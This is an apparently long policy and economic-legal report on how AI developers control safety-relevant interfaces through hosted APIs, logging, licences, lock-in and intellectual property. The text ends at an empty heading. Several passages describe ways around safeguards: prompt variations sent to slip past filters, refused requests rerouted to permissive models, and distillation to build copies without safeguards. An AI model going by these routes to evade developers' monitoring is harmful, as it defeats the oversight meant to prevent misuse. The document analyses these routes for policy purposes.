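# Whether AI developers can keep control of safety-relevant interfaces through proprietary standards and licensing

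## What a safety-relevant interface is and how a firm can control one

In computing, an interface is the defined point at which a person or program makes requests of another program. Most businesses that use a large AI model never hold a copy of it. They send requests to computers that the developer or one of its cloud partners runs. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests a program may send and the replies it gets. A model that customers can reach only through an API is a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

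An interface is safety-relevant if it lets someone see, limit or stop harmful use, or lets outsiders check a model's behaviour. AI developers control many such interfaces today, helped by ownership, licences, patents and the cost of switching suppliers. Whether that control lasts depends on what happens when others copy the interface, sell a substitute or refuse the developer's terms.

### One request from end to end

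Suppose an employee of an insurance company types a question into a claims tool that a small software firm has built on an OpenAI model. Webber's *Who holds the keys?* describes the usual route. The insurer's systems send the question to the software firm's platform, which forwards it to the API provider. The provider runs the model, and the answer returns the same way. The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to the provider. The key usually belongs to the software firm, but some customers insist on using their own, which Webber thinks makes it harder to determine who is responsible.

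The message's layout is called its request format. One field holds the model's name, another holds the question, and so on. A protocol is a set of shared rules that separate programs use to communicate, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools.

OpenAI can intervene at several points along this route. Under its *API Organization Verification*, it may ask for business records, or for a physical government ID and a selfie, before it gives access to certain models or features. Since it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI has also sorted incoming requests by risk. It may hold back the answer to a suspicious user while it runs further checks, and if the checks fail, the user sees nothing. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model.

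OpenAI cannot tell the insurer's employee apart from the software firm's other users unless the firm sends a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user. The code lets OpenAI block one person instead of sanctioning the whole firm. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may include prompts and answers, though approved customers can have their content left out. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that such logs are useful because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through.

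Last, the developer can close the account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures show that developers use this power routinely, but they are a poor measure of how much danger the bans averted, since Anthropic also bans people for being under 18 or for signing up from an unsupported country, and a banned person may open another account.

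With an open-weight model on the user's own machine, the developer has none of these openings.

### The points worth controlling

The model's endpoint, the address to which requests go, is where most of these checks happen. Five other interfaces matter for safety.

One safety-relevant interface is the reasoning record, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. It can reveal an intention that the answer conceals, and developers often hide it from customers. Another is the permission step, which determines whether an AI agent can use its tools to take an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare every proposed action with an approved scope, pause doubtful ones for a human, and refuse everything when no review is available. The customer is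 responsible for these checks. OpenAI's approval covers access to the model and does not change the customer's tools.

In practice, whoever writes the client software controls the permission step. The client is the program through which a user or agent reaches the model. For coding agents, it is often called a harness. A developer that wants to control the permission step has to either supply the client or block clients made by others.

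Outside researchers also need an interface to test a model independently, and they often need deeper access than customers get. An assistant on a phone depends on operating system functions such as hearing a wake word, reading the screen or acting inside another app. The owner of the operating system grants access to those functions, and may compete with the firm that made the assistant.

### Four instruments of control

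Running the service is the only means of control that works without anyone else's cooperation. The operator can refuse a request when it arrives, and the user has no file to tamper with. But the operator cannot recall an answer already given or block a request sent to someone else.

A contract or licence does not technically prevent misuse, but it gives the developer grounds to close an account or sue if someone who agreed to the terms breaks them. The terms can apply even where the developer does not run the machines. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the company's most capable models, the data rules apply wherever customers access those models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For downloadable weights, almost the only control left to the developer is a behavioural-use licence, which permits copying but forbids listed harmful uses. The developer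 has to learn of a breach before it can enforce the licence.

A firm can enforce intellectual property rights (copyright, patents, trade secrets) even against people who never signed a contract with it. It may be able to get a court to stop a rival from copying protected code or using a patented method. This form of control is slow, and it covers only the parts of an interface that the law lets someone own.

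A customer is locked in when the expense and effort of leaving a supplier outweigh the benefit of a better offer elsewhere. Locked-in customers accept terms they would otherwise reject, even though they are free to leave. Lock-in is strongest for firms that have built their work around one supplier. A fraudster with a new account loses little by moving, so lock-in probably does more to hold legitimate customers to a developer's terms than to keep dangerous customers where the developer can monitor them.

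### Structured access and the GPT-3 conditions

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gives the fullest safety argument for keeping models behind a service. It starts from the observation that a trained model is both a file, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the file hands over the tool as well, but a developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

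Shevlane argues against publishing part of the information and holding back the rest, because practical knowledge has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft released its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the developers worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, while the rest could not use it at all. Published information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and nobody can take it back.

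Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the model or its filters, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can leave medicine in the training data but refuse customers who want to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the safeguards by retraining the model, or from using its outputs to build a copy. Shevlane considers enforcing both sets of controls on the user's own hardware, with licence keys, encrypted weights and models that resist retraining, but thinks this would be difficult. On a cloud service, the developer can monitor use, set quotas, apply different rules to different users and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

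The main example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI (2020) released through an API, at first in a private beta. OpenAI approved both customers and uses. Before an application could go live, it had to pass a production review, which covered how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were and how its maker would deal with misuse. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (faked grassroots support), and for applications with too few guardrails. In practice, according to Shevlane, extracting keywords from a passage was generally acceptable, spam was not, and social media posts were evaluated case by case. OpenAI discouraged open-ended chatbots, but one that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass.

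Experience supports the argument to some extent, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Looking back after two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, which is a reason to want rules that a developer can revise. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models. The company pointed out that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models themselves without any contact with OpenAI.

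But a developer can control access to an interface and still require little of the firms that use it. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress' *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly* called the safety requirements on firms that built products on AI developers' APIs "almost nonexistent". The closest current successor to the GPT-3 conditions is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which covers a narrower field, security work. It offers three tiers of access, with identity checks at every tier and at most 25 users in the highest. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

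### The objection: one gate, several purposes

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. The first was that sales would pay for research, safety and policy work, the second was that few firms could afford to run such large models themselves, and the third was concern about misuse. Three months later OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. These commercial interests don't make the safety reason false, and Shevlane grants that the arrangement was partly commercial. But a firm restricts access in the same way whatever its motive, so an outsider who sees a refusal often cannot tell why the firm refused.

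Shevlane addresses the broader complaint that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replies first that open release distributes less power than people suppose. Each user is free to use the model but has no say over how others use it. Many AI tools also favour those who are already powerful. An employee, for example, cannot turn a worker-surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane also argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access and oblige developers to admit outside researchers. The reply depends mainly on this second argument, as Shevlane more or less concedes, because without such a body the developer keeps the power.

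So far, no such obligation has greatly changed how outside scrutiny usually works. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and began with "a very limited number" of researchers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers still depend on the developer's discretion and often can only send inputs and read outputs. They rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and developers sometimes update it during testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares the providers' research programmes and finds none with long-term access that renews automatically. Developers have reasons for caution. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which favours wider access, acknowledges that testers might leak proprietary information, though it describes this as unlikely, and that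 hosting them takes staff time.

A dispute that was still unresolved in December 2026 shows how much the terms of access matter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is too late, because serious incidents can arise during development. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) then announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* later reported a complaint from Apollo's head of research that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one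 part of one model's training". OpenAI says Apollo gets models, training records and monitoring information. OpenAI may cut confidential material from the final report, but Apollo kept the right to describe publicly the limits it worked under.

### Format, service and final use

"Controlling an interface" can mean three things. A firm controls the format if it can decide who may build software that sends or accepts the same messages, and how the layout changes. It controls the service if it can decide which requests a particular model answers. It controls final use if it can control what people do with the answers, but no developer has much of that power once the text or code has left its servers.

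A firm can have one of these without the others. OpenAI could lose all control over its request format and still refuse any request that reaches its own machines. Even with a complete legal monopoly on the format, it would not know what the insurer's employee did with the reply. Developers try to extend their control of the service towards final use by enlisting their customers, which depends on those customers keeping their word. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its abuse logs responsible for their users' conduct. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm can use its cyber programme on behalf of clients. Under the managed-service option, those clients receive finished work and never prompt the model.

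Three tests show how sturdy a given form of control is.

1. Somebody copies the format. Does the developer lose anything that mattered for safety, or only a commercial advantage?
2. A rival service appears, perhaps one that runs an open-weight model. Can the people whom the developer refused simply go there?
3. A powerful customer or a state refuses the terms. Who gives way, and over what?

A dispute over logs in 2026 involved both the second and third. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including for business customers whose data it had previously not retained. Many firms in regulated industries found that hard to accept. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that would look for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI staff see any of the content. Axios'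 *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies. Anthropic changed its policy on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design, developed with more than 100 customers, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage and warnings go to their own staff. Anthropic gave up custody of the logs and the requirement that its own staff review them. It kept the automated detection, and its usage policy and real-time filters still apply to all traffic.

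States can exert more pressure. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Later that month OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government decided who could have an account, though the companies still ran the servers and checked the accounts. By November Anthropic listed Fable 5 as generally available. Britain had less leverage. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get the two companies' new models to test.

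## What economic theory predicts about standards and lock-in

In September 2026 Anthropic loosened its data-retention rule after business customers objected and OpenAI previewed an alternative. Economists have long studied how demanding a supplier's terms can become before customers leave, and they worked out much of the theory in the 1980s with telephones, computers and video games in mind. The theory applies to AI fairly directly if a supplier's terms include its safety rules as well as its price.

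### Network effects and compatibility

A product has network effects if each user gets more out of it as other people take it up. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three ways this happens. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and more mechanics know how to repair a common make of car. The computer is the closest match to AI. When a request format is widely used, more tools support it and more programmers already know it, but a business otherwise has little reason to care how many others use the same model.

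In Katz and Shapiro's model, each buyer is willing to pay a basic amount for the product plus a bonus, v(y), where y is the number of users the buyer expects its network to have. The bonus grows with y, though each extra user adds less than the one before. Buyers form expectations, firms decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium those expectations prove correct. If the products are incompatible, y includes only one firm's customers. If they are compatible, y includes every firm's customers, so the smallest firm's product carries the same bonus as the leader's.

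When products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes, and one firm may take the whole market simply because buyers expected it to. In the model, full compatibility always raises total sales if becoming compatible is a one-off expense, but the leader loses the advantage of its larger network. Firms with large networks or strong reputations therefore tend to resist compatibility even when the public would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to want it, sometimes even when the cost to society outweighs the benefit.

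Whether the leader can resist compatibility depends on how firms achieve it. The leader can veto a jointly agreed standard, because every firm that adopts it must consent, but another firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell developed a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. A firm can also design its product to a rival's specifications, as an AI company does when its servers accept requests formatted for OpenAI's. The leader can still sue, and Katz and Shapiro noted numerous court cases over video games and personal computers. It can also make conversion expensive, for example by changing the format often.

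Users may be slow to leave a standard even after a better one arrives. Those who move first put up with incompatibility until others follow, so everyone may wait. Users can also rush to a new standard and strand those who stayed with the old one.

Economists disagree about how often network effects lead a whole market to "tip" to one standard. In *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, Simcoe and Watson (2019) point to many prominent cases in which incompatible standards have persisted, and examine failures of coordination in fields from railway gauges to internet browsers. Liebowitz and Margolis go further and argue that ownership and contracts can deal with many of the problems attributed to network effects. AI may therefore not settle on a single format, and if it does, the format's originator may not control it.

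### Switching costs

Customers can be locked in by other people's choices, through network effects, or by their own past choices, through switching costs. In their 2006 survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer write that a switching cost arises when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. The investment may be in equipment, training or a working relationship. For a firm that uses an AI model, it is probably mostly in the software, prompts and tests that its staff have tuned to that model.

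A simple model of lock-in has two periods, two identical sellers and one customer, who incurs a switching cost s to change sellers. In the second period, the rival offers the product at cost, so the current seller can charge almost s above cost and still keep the customer. Both sellers foresee this and compete for the customer in the first period by pricing s below cost. Over the two periods, the customer pays exactly what the products cost to make, so lock-in does no harm in this case.

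Farrell and Klemperer don't think real markets usually work so well, and on balance they expect switching costs to raise prices. One reason is that contracts often leave future terms open, and a safety rule can be one of those terms. Firms that built products on Anthropic's models before June 2026, for example, could hardly have bargained for a discount to offset a retention rule that did not yet exist.

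Switching costs also affect which rivals can enter. A seller that has many captive customers and must charge everyone the same price may keep that price high and let new customers go elsewhere. Small entrants can survive by selling to those new customers, but an entrant that needs to win over the seller's existing customers has a much harder time.

### The IBM PC

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argues that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales channels, service staff or software that customers need along with the invention. A revised version of the article, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the example of EMI, the British firm that pioneered the CAT scanner and introduced it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI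 could provide. General Electric and Technicare already had those capabilities and developed competing scanners. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

IBM had the complementary assets that EMI lacked. In 1980 it gave a team one year to build a personal computer. The team bought standard parts from outside suppliers, along with an Intel processor and an operating system that Microsoft adapted for the machine. IBM wrote the basic input/output software itself, which Teece considers a fairly simple job. IBM could have used its own patented hardware and copyrighted software, but then it would have had to quickly produce a full range of accessories and programs itself. Instead it published technical information about the operating system, and by mid-1983 there were at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the PC. Software writers took the risk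 largely because IBM's name more or less guaranteed that the PC would sell.

The same openness let other firms sell clones, computers that ran the same programs. According to West (2003), in *How open is open enough?*, IBM unexpectedly lost in court over copyright in its built-in software, then spent billions of dollars over a decade trying and failing to regain its leadership. Control of the platform passed to Microsoft and Intel, which owned the parts that the clones needed. The "IBM PC" gradually became the "Wintel" platform, named after Windows and Intel.

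Teece counts the PC as a great success because IBM must have earned a good return on a modest piece of technology, while West treats it as a case of IBM losing control. Both can be right, but the loss of control matters more for safety rules, because a firm can keep making money from an interface long after it stops setting the conditions of use.

The comparison with AI is limited. Anyone who bought a clone had a complete working computer and did not need IBM. A company that copies a hosted model's request format still needs another model to answer the requests. In this respect, the hosted model is more like the Intel processor than IBM's design. Open weights are closer to the clones, since anyone who has them can keep using the model without the developer.

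West describes a tension for a standard's owner between adoption and "appropriability", the ability to keep the returns for itself. Owners tend to accept open standards if their firms are too small to pay for their own research, if buyers are strong enough to insist or if an open standard already dominates the market. They may also compete on some other part of the system.

West found two compromises among the computer makers of the late 1990s. Apple opened part of its OS X operating system completely and kept full control of the rest. Sun Microsystems released all the source code for its Java software but attached conditions, including compatibility tests and royalties on commercial redistribution. An AI developer that lets anyone copy its request format but keeps the model on its own servers does roughly what Apple did. Releasing weights under a behavioural-use licence is closer to Sun's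 approach.

### How much restriction a customer will tolerate

These ideas can be combined into a rough test of whether a customer will put up with a safety rule. Let r be what the rule costs the customer, beyond the cost of any similar rule at the best rival. Let q be the developer's lead in quality over that rival, s the cost of switching, n the extra benefit of the developer's larger network and p the developer's price premium. The customer stays only if

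r ≤ q + s + n − p

All terms must be in the same unit, such as dollars per user per month, with one-off costs spread over time. The inequality extends Farrell and Klemperer's two-period case, in which the seller could raise its price by the full s. Here the seller can use some of s to impose a rule instead.

The table is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Situation | q | s | n | p | Highest r the customer will accept |
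|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, proprietary format | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Better model, open format | 30 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Equal rival, proprietary format | 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Equal rival, open format | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 | −10 |

The customer accepts a rule that costs it 40 while the developer has both the better model and a proprietary format. If the format is open, the customer leaves over the same rule. If the rival's model is also just as good, the customer leaves even without a rule, unless the developer lowers its price. Matching the rival's price would raise the limit, the highest rule cost the customer will accept, from −10 to 5. A developer that can afford a discount can therefore use it to offset the cost of a safety rule to the customer.

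In practice r varies from one user to another. A rule against writing malicious software barely affects most customers but severely restricts a few. Suppose the limit is 45, and that r is 1 for 98 out of 100 customers and 80 for the other two. Those two leave. The developer has kept 98% of its customers and could reasonably say that the rule has hardly hurt its business, but it can no longer observe the people the rule was aimed at. Fraudsters with new accounts may leave even sooner, because their s is low.

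A developer therefore can't tell whether its rule works from the fact that it kept most of its customers and lost two. If the rival's model is much worse at the forbidden task, the two who left can do less harm than before. They may also be harmless, like a security researcher who writes attack code to test a defence. Judging the rule requires knowing who left and what they could do afterwards.

Theory can't supply these numbers. Even for ordinary products, Farrell and Klemperer found only a few studies that tried to measure switching costs directly. One estimated the average cost of changing breakfast cereals at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Another estimated the cost of switching bank loans in Norway at about 4% of the loan. These studies assume that customers don't think ahead, although most of the theory is about customers who do. For AI, someone would have to count the hours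 it takes to move an application to another model. They would also have to test rival models on the forbidden tasks in particular, since a model that is worse on average may be just as good at one of them. Finding out where refused users go would be harder, because the developer can't see what they do on other companies' servers.

### Open protocols and common safety checks

Some researchers want policy to reduce s and n. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that companies will try to hold users through "context" instead, meaning conversation histories, documents, code and remembered preferences. More context improves answers, which attracts more users, who supply more context. A user who leaves may lose years of it. *Protocols and Power* proposes open protocols as a remedy, such as MCP, which Anthropic lets anyone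 use. An application that can fetch a user's data from many services through one common connector can change models more easily.

A protocol doesn't help if the company holding the data refuses to release it. In August 2025, when the brief came out, OpenAI gave outside developers no way to fetch what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even with the user's consent. Moure and colleagues therefore want rules requiring large platforms and AI developers to share such data with applications the user has authorised. They also want those applications to be able to act for the user, for instance by sending an email. Their precedent is in Europe, where banks must give licensed firms free access to account data and payment functions.

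The brief also contains a safety argument for openness. Moure and colleagues expect that a company whose users can't easily leave may eventually let its safeguards, privacy and answer quality decline. But they don't claim that open protocols are enough to keep a market competitive. Email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate email and browsers.

The main safety objection is that openness can weaken a check that everyone currently has to pass. Moure and colleagues mention OpenRouter, which lets developers switch models as prices or features change. They present this flexibility as a benefit, and for most purposes it is, but an application can also use it to send a refused request to a more permissive model. In response to security concerns, the brief draws on lessons from banking and suggests accrediting developers, limiting how fast they can make requests and settling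 who is liable. Those measures would help protect a user's data from a bad application, but would do less to stop a user and a developer who both want to get round a refusal.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, distinguishes technical interoperability, which means connecting different systems, from regulatory interoperability, which means deliberately making rules consistent, for example between countries. Regulatory interoperability is partly meant to keep international firms from seeking out the most lenient regulator.

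Technical and regulatory interoperability have opposite effects on the inequality. Technical interoperability lowers s and n, so customers will tolerate less restriction from any one developer. Regulatory interoperability lowers r, because r includes only the part of a restriction that a customer could escape by switching suppliers. If every supplier enforced the same rule, r would be zero, and an open format would not weaken the rule. But customers could still escape the rule if one lenient supplier offered a good enough model, or if they could run open weights themselves.

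An open protocol can include its own common check. MCP specifies how a program should prove it has permission to use a service over the web, but Moure and colleagues note that this step is optional. Making this step compulsory would require authority over the protocol or over the companies that use it.

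## What the law lets a firm own or forbid

Ownership would give a developer one legal way to require safety checks. If a developer owned its request format, it could license the format only to companies that ran its checks, and sue any company that used the format without running them.

### Copyright in an interface

The leading American case concerns Java, Oracle's software platform. Java has a large library of ready-made routines, which programmers call up by typing short standard commands. The commands depend on "declaring code", which gives each routine its name and its place in the library, while separate code carries out the routine's task. When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that programmers who knew Java could keep using familiar commands. FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Holds That Google's Use of Oracle's Java API Is Fair* puts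 the copied lines at 0.4% of the 2.86 million in the Java API.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle*, Google won in the trial court but lost on appeal, where the judges ruled that copyright covered the code and that Google's use was not fair. In April 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the appeal ruling by six votes to two in *Google LLC v. Oracle*. The majority found that the copying was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts applying it consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

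The justices assumed "for argument's sake" that copyright covered the code, so they did not decide whether anyone can own an interface. Their reason, quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*, was that technology and business were changing too quickly for them to answer more than the dispute required. Commentators differ on how much the ruling settles. Mossoff, in *Declaring Computer Code Uncopyrightable with a Creative Fair Use Analysis*, treats it as effectively a denial of copyright. Dorsey & Whitney's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) asks whether it is narrower than it seems, and points out that the majority said it was not overturning or modifying earlier fair-use cases.

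A company that copies an AI developer's request format can make most of Google's arguments, because it takes some field names and their arrangement, writes its own server software, and lets programmers reuse what they know. But the majority gave weight to the fact that Android was not a market substitute for the version of Java it drew on, as FindKnowDo notes, and a rival model that answers the same requests does compete with the original service. The rival could reply that customers came for its model, not for the field names. It might also win at an earlier stage, because the US copyright statute excludes any "method of operation" from protection, and a list of fields for making a request closely resembles one.

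The European Union's Court of Justice answered more of the question in 2012, in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. SAS sold statistical software, and customers wrote scripts for it in SAS's programming language. World Programming studied licensed copies, without seeing the source code, and wrote a rival program that ran the same scripts. The court held that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files, but left open whether a language or file format could be copyrighted as a work in its own right. It also held that a licensee may study how a program behaves to work out the ideas behind it, and that a licence cannot take this right away. Request formats resemble file formats, so a rival that copies a request format probably starts from a stronger legal position in Europe than in the United States.

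EU law also lets a lawful user decompile a program (translate it back into readable code) when there is no other way to make an independently written program work with it. Contract terms that forbid this are void. The user may decompile only the parts needed for compatibility, and may not use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression. The right matters little for a hosted model, because the developer publishes its request format for customers and keeps the program that runs the model on servers, so users have no copy to decompile. The right is more useful for client software, such as a coding agent that exchanges undocumented messages with its maker's servers.

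Copyright therefore gives a firm little control over who uses a request format, though patents may add some. But SAS did much better in the United States by relying on its licence, which banned reverse engineering. Courts there held World Programming liable for breaking the licence and for fraud, with damages of about $79 million. A firm that cannot own an interface may therefore still be able to restrict people who agreed to its terms.

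### Who owns weights and outputs

AI developers' terms usually contain two kinds of ban. One is on using the model to build a competitor, as when OpenAI forbade customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The other is on harmful uses, such as impersonating people, interfering in elections or making weapons. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, ask whether an American court would enforce either kind. They begin with copyright, which an owner can enforce even against people who never agreed to any terms.

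The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. It compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the machine determines how they are carried out. If anyone can claim the output, it is probably a user whose prompt or later editing was creative enough. Most developers also disclaim ownership of outputs.

Weights are long lists of numbers that an automated training process sets. The developer's staff choose the data and the methods but do not write the numbers. Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably outside copyright too, both for this reason and because weights are functional. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that nobody typed. They distinguish it from weights because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

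A developer could instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. That claim would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work. The software that runs the weights probably does qualify for copyright, but users can easily find or write a substitute.

The consequences are most serious for open-weight models. An open-source licence works because the owner can withdraw a user's permission to copy if the user breaks the conditions. If the developer never had the right to forbid copying, its behavioural-use licence is at best a contract.

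### Who has agreed to the terms

American courts generally enforce online terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, and tend not to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Sign-in pages that mention the terms without asking for agreement fall in between. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, Anthropic required new users to accept its terms, and Meta required the same of anyone who downloaded its Llama models from the official source. But people often repost open weights with the licence changed or missing, so someone who downloads a reposted copy may not have agreed to any terms.

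A developer can also lose contractual control of its model's outputs. Suppose a student puts ten thousand questions to ChatGPT and posts the answers online, and a start-up then trains a model on them. The start-up made no promise to OpenAI, and the student may not have broken one, since AI companies generally let users share outputs. Meta had a similar problem when it sued Bright Data, a company that had scraped Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 the court rejected Meta's contract claim because the terms for account holders did not apply to collecting public posts without logging in.

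### When federal law displaces a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can defeat a claim even over material that copyright does not protect, because a company could otherwise use a contract to recreate a right that Congress chose not to grant.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, reasoning that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of breaching its terms by displaying lyrics copied from the site.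 Genius did not own the songs, and the court rejected the claim because it sought to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley think the facts are almost the same in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs.

Another form of preemption applies when a contract would frustrate the purposes of federal law. X, formerly Twitter, also sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. In 2024 Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, dismissed X's claims on this ground. X did not own its users' posts, and Alsup thought enforcing X's mass-market terms would give the company a "private copyright system". He made an exception for state privacy laws, which protect a different interest.

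Neither decision carries much weight as precedent, and neither case involved an AI model. The Genius ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels, and no other judge has to follow Alsup's decision. Legal analysis can show what a developer would have to prove and which earlier rulings each side would cite, but not how often developers would win.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. That is only weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable. A developer may stay out of court because the offender is abroad or has no money. Henderson and Lemley suggest that it may also not want to win, because a ruling that strengthened terms of use would help websites that object to AI companies' scraping.

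### Why bans on competitors fare worse

A ban on training competing models restricts copying and reuse of the outputs, so it is the clause most likely to look like private copyright. It also invites objections under competition law. A company can usually refuse to deal with others, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only with people who promise not to compete. In one older case, a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from writing competing software for 99 years. A developer that defends its own training on other people's public work as fair use would also have to explain in court why nobody may train on its outputs.

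Bans on harmful use are more likely to survive preemption. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign through ChatGPT and is sued by OpenAI for breach of contract. The group copied text that OpenAI does not own, which counts in favour of preemption. But OpenAI could argue that it objects to the posts' purpose and the damage they did to the company, neither of which has much to do with copying. Similarly, a term against impersonation protects privacy, and one against malicious code protects public safety. Specific terms of this kind are more likely to survive than vague ones or terms about copying. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once threatened to collect money from users whose infringement of others' intellectual property cost it money. Henderson and Lemley think a court would probably have treated that clause like the one in the Genius case.

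They welcome this ranking because they regard the no-competition clauses as bad policy. The ranking is less helpful to structured access, the approach Shevlane defends, which depends partly on stopping users from building a copy of the model without its safeguards. Even if a developer bans distillation for real safety reasons, a court may treat the clause as a restraint on competitors. The developer might do better with a narrower clause, such as one that bans only copies without safeguards, but no court has tested that idea.

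### Remedies, and closing the account

A developer that proves a breach still has to prove a loss, which is hard for a company that claims no ownership of the output. Other American laws offer less help than their names suggest:

- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** punishes hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, people who may lawfully enter a site do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.
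- **The Digital Millennium Copyright Act** forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office's view is that getting round a model's refusals does not count.
- **Trespass** to a company's servers generally requires harm to the servers themselves, at least in California. In late 2024 a court did let X pursue a claim that scraping had caused server failures.
- **Trade secret law** expressly permits reverse engineering.

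A developer has a stronger legal position when someone has bypassed a login. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group under the anti-hacking statute and other laws for using stolen API keys to generate harmful images through its hosted OpenAI service. Because the keys were stolen, Microsoft had a claim that did not depend on whether its usage rules were enforceable.

For a hosted model, the developer can usually skip all this and close the account. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, for a group supporting his campaign. OpenAI did not have to go to court or show a loss. By contrast, when unofficial copies of the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online, Meta sent takedown requests to the sites that hosted them, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

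Even a refusal of service has legal limits. LinkedIn tried to block hiQ, a data company, from scraping its public profiles, and a court ordered it to stop blocking while the case continued. But those pages were open to everyone, and an outsider would find it harder to demand access to a model behind a login and a payment page.

### What the standard terms contain

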